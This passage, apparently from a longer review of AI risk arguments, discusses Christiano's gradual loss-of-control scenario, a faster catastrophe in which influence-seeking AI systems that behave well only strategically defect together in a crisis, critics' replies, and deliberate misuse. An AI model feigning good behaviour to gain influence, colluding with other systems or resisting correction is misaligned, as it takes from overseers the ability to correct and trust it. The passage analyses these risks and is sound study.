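People could also lose control without any system seizing it. In 2019 Christiano described a future in which many AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, until human intentions no longer steer society. In one of his examples, trial and error can reveal what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen this bias by trying huge numbers of strategies.

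At first, people notice when a proxy fails and replace it. As the economy becomes more complex, finding the failures becomes too hard for unaided people, so they give that job to AI systems, which also pursue something measurable. Suppose reviewers can check half of all automated decisions, and the number of decisions doubles every year. After five years, the same reviewers can check only one in 64. Meanwhile, people do get richer for a time, informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

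In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take the work back from AI systems. Nobody else may be able to do it nearly as efficiently, and by the time people realise that things are going badly, the systems may be able to prevent the change. He imagined 10 billion people alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability, some of which run armies. His default picture is of a very rich person whose orders somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. If people pushed back hard, he thought violent conflict was more likely than gradual drift.

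Christiano also described a faster catastrophe. Some systems might seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour brings more of it. During a war or a major cyberattack, many of them could stop cooperating at the same time, and people would depend on them too heavily to recover. One objection is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a breakdown and so would police the others. But a breakdown doesn't require a prior agreement. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many military commanders became warlords once central authority had failed.

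A critic of the gradual scenario replied in 2019 with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In the late 1940s Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to a wide class of problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig gave up on the computer's menus and ate sensibly. The critic argued that people apply a new tool widely, notice where it gives absurd answers and stop using it there, just as they didn't forget about love or justice because computers couldn't calculate them.

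Defenders of the scenario reply that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. He could read the menu and refuse it, whereas a system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone sees its plan. One of them also expects the scenario to apply only when AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and no earlier tool has come close. This answers the historical objection but makes the scenario harder to test, because life before that point may look normal.

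The critic also asked why AI already in wide use showed so little sign of the problem. Defenders pointed to social media, though researchers still dispute its harm. A third objection was that machine learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data, and that there was no reason to single out measurement. Defenders replied that progress would probably remove those weaknesses before solving the measurement problem. That reply looks weaker now that language models can score many things nobody could score before, although their scores are proxies too.

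Grace makes the related point that corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, have abilities far beyond any individual's and seek power, yet few people expect them to end civilisation. She argues that if corporations are safer because they consist of people, the case against AI has to include that reason. Christiano's scenario comes close to including it. A company that asks for something monstrous today needs employees who will carry it out, and that restraint weakens as AI systems replace them.

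People who accept the scenario disagree about how bad it would be. One reader imagined that everyone alive would lead a good life but lack influence over the long-term future. Others expected daily life to get worse too. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, even the first outcome is an existential catastrophe if nobody can ever reverse it. They add that handing over decisions isn't by itself enough to count as one, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems and the means to replace them.

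Gradual loss of control requires less of the technology than a takeover does. It relies on premises 1, 4 and 5, but the systems need only be cheaper and faster than people at most work, not better than the best people. No system has to plan a takeover, and competition can make the systems hard to correct. This scenario would be less plausible if, as automation spread, organisations regularly took back work from AI once a measure stopped serving its purpose, and could do so without going out of business. Christiano himself thought it more likely than not that people would avoid catastrophe. If early systems mostly do what people want, people can use them to improve the next ones.

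### Harm on purpose

Sometimes people give a system a harmful objective on purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system that works as intended. The argument then doesn't need premise 4, because the objective can perfectly match the purpose of the person who sets it, or premise 5, because the damage is the aim. That person can also make the system persistent and resistant to correction. Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give a system the goal of gaining power, in which case the dispute over instrumental goals would no longer matter.

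Such cases could be worse than accidents. Marklund and colleagues argue that clearing a rainforest, which harms its animals as a by-product, is much better for the animals than deliberate torture would be. Like a torturer, a malicious system would seek out bad outcomes, so it could push the value of the future well below the orthogonal value.

Destructive aims may also be easier to state and check than beneficial ones, and if so, training would favour them. Anyone can see whether a library has burned down, but judging whether it is a good library requires opinions about thousands of books. Attackers also need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to find them all. If a building has 1,000 locks and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, there is a 63% chance that at least one is faulty.

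Many beneficial aims are as easy to check as destructive ones, such as proving a theorem, speeding up a program or lowering the infection rate in a vaccine trial. Some destructive aims are also very hard to practise. Someone who wants to bring down a government can't reset the country after each failure, and the first attempt warns the defenders. Human extinction can be specified precisely, but no verifier could observe a success for a system to learn from.

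The advantage can also reverse with scale. It is easy to burn one copy of a book but difficult to destroy every copy. If a disaster strikes 1,000 communities and each independently has a 1% chance of surviving, the probability that at least one survives is 99.996%. A single cause that affected them all in the same way would remove most of that protection. Aims that would be catastrophic if achieved therefore differ in more than scale from the destructive aims that are easy to check.

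The same technical ability can often serve helpful or harmful aims. In 2022, researchers reported that they could redirect a drug-design model to design toxic molecules. But a computed result harms nobody until someone acts on it, and the real-world obstacles that slow helpful uses of AI also slow many harmful ones. Attacks on computer networks are an important exception, because AI can both practise and carry out these attacks on computers.

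The argument that someone could deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe depends on premises 1 and 3, and on premise 2 only where human skill isn't already enough. It also requires a person or group with a very destructive aim, access to a capable system and enough reach to carry out that aim. Evidence against this danger would be that defenders with equally capable systems kept closing weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, even as access spread. A few years without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence, because most people with access don't want to cause one and a single exception might be enough.
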